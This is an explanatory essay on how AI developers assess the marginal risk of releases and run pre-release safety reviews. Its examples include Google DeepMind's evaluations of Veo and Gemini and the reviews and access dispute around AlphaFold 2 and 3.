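A baseline is the situation without the release, and developers can choose from several. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

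OpenAI has measured added risk against both an old baseline and a current one. Under its April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it assesses whether a model gives novices more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. When the company prepared to publish its gpt-oss weights later that year, it also compared gpt-oss with models already available, including three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about the model once the weights were released.

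A baseline fixed in 2021 becomes less realistic every year, and eventually a developer would fail a model for abilities that any free tool offers. A baseline that moves with the market describes the real choice more accurately, but it lets risk build up.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* defends comparing a model with existing tools, but warns that a single comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow. Since people can weaken an open model's safeguards, p₁ should be the chance of success with the model as they are likely to alter it, and may need to be reassessed when they do.

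### "Others already offer this"

Developers often argue that releasing a model adds little risk because similar models are already available. This is partly right, since a language model hardly helps an attacker by repeating facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

Some companies' safety policies take account of the risk that competitors' models already pose. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of these mentioned risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the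 time that it might lower its safeguards in such a case because it would add only a small amount of risk. It has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate appendix on competitors.

In terms of the formula, the argument is that p₀ already equals p₁. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for this to be true of misuse: bad actors must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

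The first condition alone can make a large difference. In the example of the 10,000 scammers, if a rival's tool already gives anyone who uses it a 2.0% chance of success, but only half of them have heard of it, the other 5,000 are still at 0.5%. If a famous company then releases a tool with the same capabilities and everyone hears about it, those 5,000 move up to 2.0%, which means 75 more successes and $825,000 in added losses.

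The argument that a new model adds little risk when similar ones are already available is weaker still for unintended harm. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot that gives the same advice to different people harms more people. Those people weren't looking for dangerous advice, so they wouldn't have found it elsewhere. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase with the number of people exposed.

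A company also has to know what its competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it. Even its own model can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's filters are harder to assess from outside, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to judge them weak.

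Other industries use comparisons too, but usually to stop safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies may include in the comparison models they expect competitors to release, each can behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

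### How small additions build up

Suppose a developer approves any release that adds less than $500,000 in losses compared with the tools already on the market. Five voice-cloning tools come out one after another, and each raises scammers' chance of success by 0.2 percentage points.

| Release | Chance of success afterwards | Added harm against the previous tool | Added harm against the original tools |
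|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Second | 2.2% | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Third | 2.4% | $220,000 | $660,000 |
| Fourth | 2.6% | $220,000 | $880,000 |
| Fifth | 2.8% | $220,000 | $1,100,000 |

Every release passes, but together they add $1.1 million. If the developers had kept the original tools as the baseline, the third release would have failed. The same thing happens whether one company makes all five tools or five companies make one each, but with five companies it is less likely that anyone will add up the last column.

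The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the gradual build-up of small added risks a "boiling frog" scenario, and recommends setting a stable limit for tolerable risk before measuring additions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises particular concern about open weights, because nobody can withdraw them if the total risk gets too high. Aviation has limits that do not depend on competitors, such as the American requirement that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

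The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to judging AI developers by how much risk each one adds. It starts from a rough estimate that, with only three to ten leading developers, each should add at least a tenth of the total risk. A commenter showed that the share can be much smaller. Suppose there are three developers, and each is independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two developers create a 96% chance of disaster and three create a 99.2% chance, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though it would create an 80% risk on its own. This example strengthens the post's objection, because each developer can truthfully report that it adds little risk even when disaster is nearly certain.

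### What a developer can say in reply

In response to the table, the fifth voice-cloning company could fairly say that if it withholds its tool, scammers can still use the fourth one and succeed 2.6% of the time. Withholding the tool can prevent $220,000 of losses, not $1.1 million, and may prevent none if the tool is no better than the fourth. A limit on the total works only if someone can apply it to every company. Anthropic partly recognised this in its earlier policy, promising that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

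Kapoor and colleagues warn that their six steps are not enough to decide on a release, because they leave out the benefits and what would be lost by not releasing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of the benefits of open weights, such as adapting a model to a minority language. A tool that adds $220,000 in fraud might still be worth having if it gives thousands of people who have lost their speech a voice like their own.

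A developer that counts only the 0.2 points of harm its model adds to that of existing tools should also count only the benefit it adds. If four companies already sell good voice cloning, most patients can get it without a fifth. The fifth tool's added benefit might be a lower price or a language that the others don't cover, and a review should weigh that against the $220,000.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a moral judgement, and that a company's engineers and managers should not make it on their own.

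A developer can at least publish two figures for added risk, one measured against today's tools and one against a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks companies to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 partly meet this request. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company intends to be candid in them about the overall danger, even where a model adds little to it.

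### When each victim is wronged anew

Comparing a new model with existing tools works best for harms that a second source barely increases. Once a dangerous recipe is public and easy to find, another copy helps few people. But a fake recording of a woman harms her just as much even if people have already made fakes of 100,000 others, and a second fake of her can hurt her again.

A reviewer can count the woman whose voice was faked as one more success in the formula, provided the reviewer uses absolute amounts and doesn't dismiss her as an increase of 0.001%. The formula is less adequate if the person who faked her voice would otherwise have used a rival's tool. Then p₁ equals p₀ and the added harm is zero, even though someone used the developer's tool to wrong her.

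Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can correctly say that he would have developed the cancer even without its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable for failing to protect him. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims where several models contribute to one person's harm, for example through intimate images made without consent.

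The analogy is imperfect because a mine owner has direct duties to its workers, while an AI developer may never have heard of the woman whose voice a customer copies. But it explains why a developer might require proof of consent even if the check only sends some customers to a competitor. The woman has a claim not to have her voice copied without permission, however many other companies would copy it.

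## How a review before release is carried out

In a pre-release review, reviewers decide which safeguards a model needs, such as a consent check for a voice cloner, and test whether they work. Companies divide the work differently, but a complete review has seven steps.

| Step | Who usually does it | What it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing possible harms | Safety and ethics researchers, with the builders | A list of harms and of the people they could affect | Nobody tests for a harm that is missing from the list |
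| Impact assessment | The same teams, with legal and policy staff | A judgement of how likely and how bad each harm is, and of the benefits | Harms that are easy to measure get most of the attention |
| Outside advice | Specialists from universities, charities and governments | Corrections to the list and to the release plan | The company asks too late, or asks only people who will agree |
| Tests | The builders, a separate internal team, red teamers and outside evaluators | Failure rates and examples of failures | The tests do not resemble real use, or cover an earlier version |
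| Safeguards | The builders and the product teams | Filters, access limits and provenance marks | Nobody repeats the tests after adding them |
| Decision | A committee or an executive | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal | The launch date is fixed and there is no pass mark |
| Monitoring | Product and abuse teams | Incident reports and repairs | The harm happens where the company cannot see it |

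Developers rarely go through the steps just once in order, because a bad test result can only be addressed by returning to the safeguards and sometimes to the list of harms. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has publicly described its reviews since at least 2022, for models as different as AlphaFold and the video generator Veo.

### From possible harms to rules

Weidinger and colleagues, who wrote about Google's own reviews, say the list of harms comes from researchers' predictions of what could go wrong, based on what a model can do, and from tracking incidents involving AI systems already in use. Incidents show which predictions came true, but they all involve older models, so there are no recorded incidents for a new ability.

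Google's *Veo*, a technical report on Veo 3, gives an example of such a list. It separates deliberate misuse, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent, from failures in ordinary use. For example, a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" might get extreme gore when a milder scene would have met the request. The report also notes that video can exaggerate gestures and movement in ways that reinforce a stereotype, and a reviewer using a list made for still images could easily miss this.

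Google then applied its rules about what its generative models must not produce. A model could satisfy these rules by refusing every request, so Google also developed Veo to follow users' instructions as closely as possible. The report lists benefits, including cheaper film prototypes and synthetic training data for robots, but never compares them with the risks, so readers cannot tell how much harm Google would accept for a given benefit.

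Sometimes reviewers find they have no good test for a harm on the list. When DeepMind's reviewers looked at early models that combined text with pictures or video, they saw that the company needed better ways to measure bias across these combinations. Researchers adopted some existing tests and developed new ones.

Harms that nobody has listed are harder to deal with, and Google uses loosely structured red teaming to look for them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), one of the company's red teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images and video. That figure measures effort, and outsiders can learn little from it about what the team missed.

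### Advice and tests from outside

Outside specialists can tell a developer that its list of risks is wrong, and DeepMind consulted more than 30 of them before releasing AlphaFold. With Google's language models, outsiders more often test a nearly finished system. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

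For such testing, the developer has to give outside evaluators access to an unreleased model, set aside computing power and assign engineers to help them. An evaluator with three days and an ordinary account will probably find less than one with a month and the filters switched off. If a report only names the evaluator, readers can't tell how much time and access the evaluator had.

The developer also decides whether to involve outside evaluators. Google told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that it may use additional outside evaluators where it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to having a dangerous ability. The Veo 3 report mentions four forms of evaluation but describes only three, all run by Google. Another Google report on Veo lists evaluation by independent outside experts as the fourth. The omission may be an editing mistake, but it leaves readers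 unsure whether anyone outside Google tested Veo 3 before its release.

### Development and assurance evaluations

At Google DeepMind, the people building a model run development evaluations throughout training to see whether it is improving. A different group within the company runs assurance evaluations before the release decision, using prompts the builders have never seen.

Development evaluations have to be quick, so they rely heavily on automatic scoring. For Veo 3, a classifier assessed the text and the video together, because text and video that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, the words "image of a pig" become an insult when they accompany a video of someone from a marginalised group.

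The more developers use their own test results, the less trustworthy those results become. Test prompts can end up in the training data, so that the model is tested on material it has already seen. Developers may also fix only what the test measures, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Weidinger and colleagues give both problems as reasons for arm's-length tests.

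Suppose a team tries 1,000 hostile prompts on an image generator and gets 80 prohibited pictures. After several rounds of changes, the same prompts produce ten. A separate group then tries 1,000 new prompts of the same kind and gets 45. The changes cut the failure rate by a bit less than half, although the team's own results suggested a cut of seven-eighths. A committee that saw only the team's results would approve a model more than four times as likely to fail as it believed.

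If the second group handed over its 45 successful prompts, the builders could block those specific prompts, and the hidden test would soon be no better than the open one. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the builders get only "high-level findings". This protects the test but makes the findings harder to act on.

Even an unspoiled test can miss rare failures. A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts has about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 prompts without a failure. If ten million people a day each sent it one similar request, about 30,000 of them would get a prohibited result. Weidinger and colleagues note that teams need to generate outputs in bulk to find rare harms, which can strain testing systems.

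People still have to judge many of the results, and some of the material is unpleasant. A Google DeepMind committee reviews tests that involve human raters and looks for protections such as special training, a right to opt out, limits on hours and a living wage.

An assurance team at the same company also shares many of the builders' assumptions. It tests against the same content policies, so neither group will notice a harm that the policies leave out. A test result can stop a release only if there is a pass mark. Gemini 3 Flash had to meet set thresholds for child safety. For content safety generally, its model card reports that it performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better, which is reassuring only if the older model was safe enough.

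Without a pass mark, a test can find bias but not settle whether the model should be released. Google tested Veo 3 for bias by generating 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and sorting the people in them by apparent skin tone, age and gender. When the prompt did not mention race, the model appeared to favour lighter skin. Google published that finding and released the model. Its report does not mention any amount of bias that would have led to a different decision.

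### Safeguards and the ethics and safety assessment

Developers can add safeguards before and after they train a model. For Veo 3, Google filtered unsafe material out of the training data, and later added output filters and an invisible watermark. Reviewers need to know which safeguards were in place during a test. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports low rates of policy violations "with the application of safety filters". This result describes the hosted product reasonably well, but it would be poor evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because people could then run the model without those filters.

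The reviewers then combine the evidence. Google DeepMind calls this step an ethics and safety assessment. For Veo 3, the reviewing body considered the analysis of benefits and risks alongside test results from the whole project. Google also writes an internal model card for each release so that committee members see the same measures in the same format for every model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google must also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The staff who write it usually want the model to succeed, and may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

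### Who approves a release at Google DeepMind

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes review by the Institutional Review Committee, an internal group that met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and security experts. The committee could suggest that a team change or slow its research or consult more outsiders, and it endorsed the plan for releasing AlphaFold. The article does not explain what happened if a team or an executive disagreed with the committee.

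The committee's successor is the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists the council's chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Before the first Gemini release, the council held a session on how to read the upcoming assurance results.

Google has described the council's power in different ways. The web page describes the council as "advising and partnering" with research teams, while according to the Veo 2 and Veo 3 documents, it makes release decisions. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts safeguards in place.

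According to the progress report Google published two months later, the final decision on models belongs to a different body, the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which "approves model releases". Products that use a model are reviewed separately. This makes sense because much of the risk comes from the application. The same video model might be fairly safe in a professional editing tool and much riskier in an app for teenagers. A third body, the AGI Futures Council, includes members of Alphabet's board and advises on long-term questions.

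Later documents are vaguer about who reviews and approves models. The April 2026 framework leaves decisions on severe risks to "the appropriate governance function". The May 2026 card for the video model Gemini Omni Flash lists "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release, but Google DeepMind does not say there who carried them out or who made the decision. Most likely, the Launch Review forum now approves models and the council still examines the assessments. Google has not explained whether the council can stop a model that the forum wants to release.

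The framework also lets Google skip the full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. On 30 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that a small group of cybersecurity partners would get the Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report is dated October, so the partners were due to get the model before the public could read about its tests, but this does not show that Google skipped any.

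### After the launch

Google monitors its products with automatic systems and with human reviewers, who look at usage logs, user complaints and social media. Google also opens products to new countries gradually, to give teams time to consider each language. But a company sees mainly what happens on its own services. If someone makes a fake video with Veo and sends it through a private messaging app, Google may have a record of the request but not know who believed the video.

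Reviewers would like evidence of a model's effects after release, but they have to decide whether to approve the release before that evidence exists. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology*. By the time a technology's effects are clear, people have built habits and businesses around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

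Suppose a video generator tends to show doctors as light-skinned men. During training, the developer can fix this fairly easily by changing the examples or captions, but it can only guess whether the fault will matter. Two years later, researchers could count how often doctors appear as light-skinned men in real adverts and school materials, and study what children had concluded from them. The developer could still correct the model by then, but not the millions of videos people had already made with it.

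Weidinger and colleagues respond to the dilemma by testing at several points. Tests during training have the most influence over the finished model, but researchers must first find early signs that reliably predict later harm. Tests after release measure actual harm more accurately and can guide repairs.

The dilemma is most severe for published weights, because the developer loses control of the model just as wide use begins to produce evidence. Reviewers of open weights therefore have to rely much more on prediction, and should require a larger margin for error.

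### How other developers do it

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks from their most capable models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. METR is a research organisation that tests such models. The policies share a basic procedure in which the developer names the abilities that would be dangerous, tests for them, and adds safeguards if a model has them.

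The companies' frameworks differ in what they cover and who decides. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. An internal safety group made recommendations to the company's leaders, who made the decision. Microsoft's framework, from the same year, covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and advanced autonomy, and leaves the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or people they appoint. In both procedures, as in Google's, employees of the company that wants to sell the model make the final decision.

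In 2025, OpenAI stopped checking before release whether its models were dangerously persuasive, and later that year Google added harmful manipulation to its own list of risks, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. A model's ability to manipulate people could therefore delay its release at Google but go unexamined at OpenAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers manipulation, along with weapons and hacking.

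Review practices vary most among developers of open-weight models. Meta's policy allowed it to hold back a model it considered too risky. DeepSeek released R1 without reporting any tests for biological or chemical dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). DeepSeek may have run such tests privately, but if it did not, nobody can now withdraw R1's weights.

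Google's framework recommends a level of protection against theft for models with critical capabilities, but Google may depart from that level if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The framework does not explain how to compare the two, though this could be the most important judgement in the review.

### Image, speech and video models

None of the twelve developers on METR's list specialises in images, speech or video. Developers can still review models that generate these, as Google does under its general responsibility policies. But the rules on thresholds, safety cases and formal approval are in the frameworks for severe risks, and a tool for faking one person's voice will rarely come near a threshold meant for mass casualties.

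Google tested Veo 3 for catastrophic dangers. Testers asked for videos explaining explosives, nuclear materials and missiles, and found the results too inaccurate to help an attacker much. They also checked whether the model could make hacking lessons. Poor text rendering and other faults kept that risk low.

They singled out only one ability, making "quite good" deepfakes from a picture. Google compared these deepfakes with the output of dedicated tools and found that Veo's were worse and harder to control, especially the speech. The comparison helps estimate the added risk, but it is of little use to a person whose face appears in one of the videos, and it would need to be repeated for each better version of Veo.

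Google's manipulation threshold covers only models that change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". It therefore excludes cases where a scammer plays a cloned voice to a grandmother, because she interacts with the scammer and has never used the model.

Reviews of media models can also rely too much on earlier reviews. Google DeepMind's card for its image generator, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, which in turn relies on severe-risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. This is reasonable for knowledge of viruses, since a weaker version of a model is unlikely to know more, but less reasonable for making a convincing picture of a neighbour, which an image generator can do well even if it is worse at everything else.

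### What developers publish

There is much less published evidence for some models than for others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, with a section on outside testing for each kind of misuse. The card for Gemini Omni Flash, which many more people could use at launch, is four pages long and describes the kinds of safety tests Google ran but gives no results. The card for another video model, Veo 3.1 Lite, refers readers to the Veo 3 card on five subjects, and Google DeepMind (2026) adds that its own tests found no decline in safety.

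Companies also differ a good deal in the testing they report. In its July 2025 comparison of seven developers, Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and none for DeepSeek R1. Companies that publish more do better on such a count, because outsiders can see openness more easily than good testing. By November, the institute was looking more closely at the tests themselves, and noted that Anthropic had run its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but had not tested for chemical risks.

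Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. Google's head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had carried out development and assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming".

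The second reply addresses whether Google tested the model, but outsiders could not check it. The first is weak because a label does not protect the people who use a model. OpenAI made an argument similar to the first when, according to Fortune, it said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That is a better reason, as long as the more capable models have been thoroughly tested and the weaker one has no new abilities. By May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had described the company's general practice of publishing one detailed report per model family, after the family became generally available. People deciding whether to trust a new model need the report before then.

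Critics object to secrecy about decisions as well as test results. The governance section of *Frontier Safety Framework* is one paragraph long and mentions "escalation procedures" without describing any. An analysis of the policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement. A company that writes its own rules can also change them when a model is about to break them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* criticises Anthropic for withdrawing several safety and security commitments shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, and concludes that voluntary rules are unreliable.

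A developer's review of its own model can still stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal tests. Employees know the model better than anyone else and can start testing it months before outsiders can. But the public hears about cancelled releases more often than about reviewers whose objections failed, so one cancellation is weak evidence of how often reviewers' objections succeed.

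Developers have one good reason to keep some material private. If Google published its hidden prompts, they would end up in training data and the assurance tests would stop working. Weidinger and colleagues accept this but also want other scientists to be able to read and challenge the methods. Google could publish the number of hidden prompts, the failure rate and the pass mark without revealing the prompts.

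## Scientific models: protein structure and biological design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in the laboratory used to take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it in seconds from the order of the amino acids. In 2021 DeepMind freely released the model and a large set of its predictions, but in 2024 it offered the model's successor, AlphaFold 3, only through a website. The company's reviews had found that neither model would add much risk.

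### The AlphaFold 2 review

In 2020, while preparing AlphaFold 2 for a protein structure prediction competition, DeepMind started to analyse the effects of releasing it. Staff asked how the model could speed up biological research, what unintended consequences it might have, and how the company could share it responsibly. As Kavukcuoglu and colleagues acknowledge, many of the risks lay outside DeepMind's expertise, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

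DeepMind was cautious at first because it worried about accidents, deliberate harm, and what people might do with AlphaFold 2 in combination with other technologies. The specialists convinced it that the model would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Somebody who knows the shape of a toxin still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In the formula for added risk, AlphaFold 2 barely changed an attacker's chance of success. DeepMind limited this conclusion to AlphaFold 2 and expected to evaluate later advances carefully.

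The finding rests on expert judgement. DeepMind did not publish the individual opinions, so readers can't tell whether all 30 experts agreed or whether the biosecurity specialists were more worried than the biologists.

The specialists also changed what DeepMind released. AlphaFold 2 gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, and DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions with low scores. The specialists advised the company to publish them with clear labels. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) reports that a low score is a good sign that a protein is naturally disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape. Biologists would have lost that information if DeepMind had left these predictions out.

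Confidence scores also help reduce over-reliance on a model's predictions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and 40 of the wrong ones are among the 100 with the lowest scores. A biologist who checks only those 100 will catch four-fifths of the errors. Without scores, the biologist would have to check about 800 predictions to catch as many on average.

DeepMind's review committee endorsed several forms of release:

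- two papers in *Nature*, with open-source code
- a free online notebook, added soon afterwards, where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure
- a public database, run with the European Bioinformatics Institute, which began with every protein in the human body and grew to more than 200 million structures
- three-dimensional pictures in the database, with high-confidence and low-confidence regions marked
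- partnerships with researchers in underfunded areas, including Chagas disease and leishmaniasis

Specialists had also warned that a free tool could widen the gap between rich and poor fields of research, because well-funded laboratories are better placed to use it. The partnerships were a response to this warning.

By September 2022, people in more than 190 countries had used the database and code, and DeepMind knew of no misuse. This is only modest evidence of safety, because the company could not see what people did with downloaded copies.

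### The AlphaFold 3 review

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind reviewed the model. Over the whole AlphaFold project, the company had consulted more than 50 specialists in fields from DNA synthesis to national security. These may include the 30 or so from the earlier review.

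An internal team at Google DeepMind assessed the risks and benefits of AlphaFold 3 with the model's builders and outside experts, and the company's review council commented on the assessment. The reviewers compared AlphaFold 3 with existing resources, such as other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The collection already includes proteins from viruses and other pathogens. Google DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure prediction tools.

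This finding is about the risk AlphaFold 3 added beyond what was already available, and much more was available by 2024 than in 2021. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers relied mainly on the Protein Data Bank. By 2024 they also had the 200 million structures that DeepMind had helped to publish. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker could already use, but AlphaFold 3 added little risk partly because DeepMind had already released so much.

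The reviewers gave the benefits more attention than most reviewers do. One benefit was that researchers at Oxford had used AlphaFold to help find the full structure of a malaria protein that is a promising vaccine target. Google DeepMind also expected AlphaFold 3 to help with antibiotics, antiviral drugs and neglected diseases.

Although it judged the model safe, the company used the AlphaFold Server website to try out a safeguard for more powerful models. The server would block requests involving a small number of viral proteins, while trying to avoid blocking legitimate work. Screening requests is difficult because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same virus. A short list of blocked proteins causes researchers little inconvenience but also protects against very little. The company could learn much more from the trial about how often a filter hinders scientists than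 about how often it stops an attacker, since there may have been no attackers among the users.

### The dispute over the code

Scientists objected to the release because they could not properly test the model. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, although the journal's policy generally requires authors to share code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's peer reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code but not received it. He and nine others wrote to the journal. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 1,050 scientists endorsed the letter.

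The letter pointed out that the server allowed only ten predictions a day. At that rate, one researcher would need 100 days to test the model on 1,000 structures. Users also could not submit new drug-like molecules, even though the paper's central claims included predictions about such molecules. Google DeepMind had supplied pseudocode, a description of the program's steps in ordinary language and symbols, but the signatories estimated that turning it into working software would take months.

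After more than 500 people had signed, the company promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. The weights were available only on request to scientists with an academic affiliation, according to the *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues to expect approval in two or three days.

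| Release | How people could use it | Code and weights | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | Download, online notebook or database | Both public | Few |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Website only | Neither | Ten predictions a day, non-commercial use, and a restricted choice of small molecules |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Website or download | Code public; weights for academics on request | Non-commercial use only |

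The company announced the move from website to download only after the protest, although it looks like a staged release. The move also weakened the screening trial, because requests that scientists run on private copies never reach the server.

### Safety or commerce

The evidence mostly suggests that Google DeepMind set the limits for commercial reasons. It had created a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to make money from AlphaFold, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) shows how valuable investors think that business could be. Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's scientific work, told *Nature* that the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

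The terms also fit this explanation. As quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), they limit the weights and the model's output to non-commercial organisations, such as universities, charities and government bodies. They exclude even a drug company with strict security, which is probably no more dangerous than a university. The website's limit on small molecules also restricted the capability that a competitor of Isomorphic would want most.

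Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, gave some support to a safety explanation. She told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when deciding whether authors must share code. She was describing the journal's general approach and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case.

Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, argues that Google DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason for not making AlphaFold 3 open source. In 2023, the company had withheld parts of AlphaMissense, a model for studying genetic mutations, saying it wanted to prevent unsafe uses. It still published the code, so other scientists could rebuild the model with enough time and money. Johnson thinks DeepMind should have done the same with AlphaFold 3 if safety was the concern.

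A limit that a company adopts for profit can still reduce risk. For example, Google DeepMind could monitor use of its server and block requests. But a commercial limit is unlikely to match the model's risk. The company might relax the limit when the model loses its market value, even if the model has become riskier when combined with newer tools. It might also keep the limit on a harmless model that competitors want.

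### Predicting and designing

A biological design tool, such as RFdiffusion3, proposes a new molecule based on the user's description of what it should do or look like. AlphaFold works in the opposite direction and mainly provides information about molecules people already have. Design tools raise different risks because they could help someone make a toxin or pathogen more harmful than any known one.

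Griffin and colleagues use this difference to argue that AlphaFold needs its own approach to biosecurity, separate from those for design tools and for language models. They also report the case against alarm over design tools. Designing a dangerous molecule is technically difficult, and an attacker would probably find it easier to use an existing toxin. In May 2024 they knew of no credible report that anyone had tried to cause harm with such a tool. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, argues that biological models lower barriers to misuse but notes that experts still dispute by how much.

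Prediction and design are harder to separate in practice. Designers can use a structure predictor to check whether a proposed protein would fold as intended, and Wankowicz and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2's open code with helping other researchers develop design methods. A review of a predictor therefore has to consider what people will build with it. Griffin and colleagues partly accept this, since they list evaluating sets of technologies together as future work.

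*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that most assessments of AI and biology concentrate on deliberate misuse and give too little attention to laboratory accidents. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff at under-resourced laboratories with little safety training. Many of them would pass a check on their intentions, so reviewers also have to assess whether they could handle the resulting material safely.

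### Leaving data out of training

Since filters do not protect downloaded weights, some developers of biological models have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained without examples of a certain kind of virus should be bad at predicting or designing one, and every copy of the weights has the same weakness.

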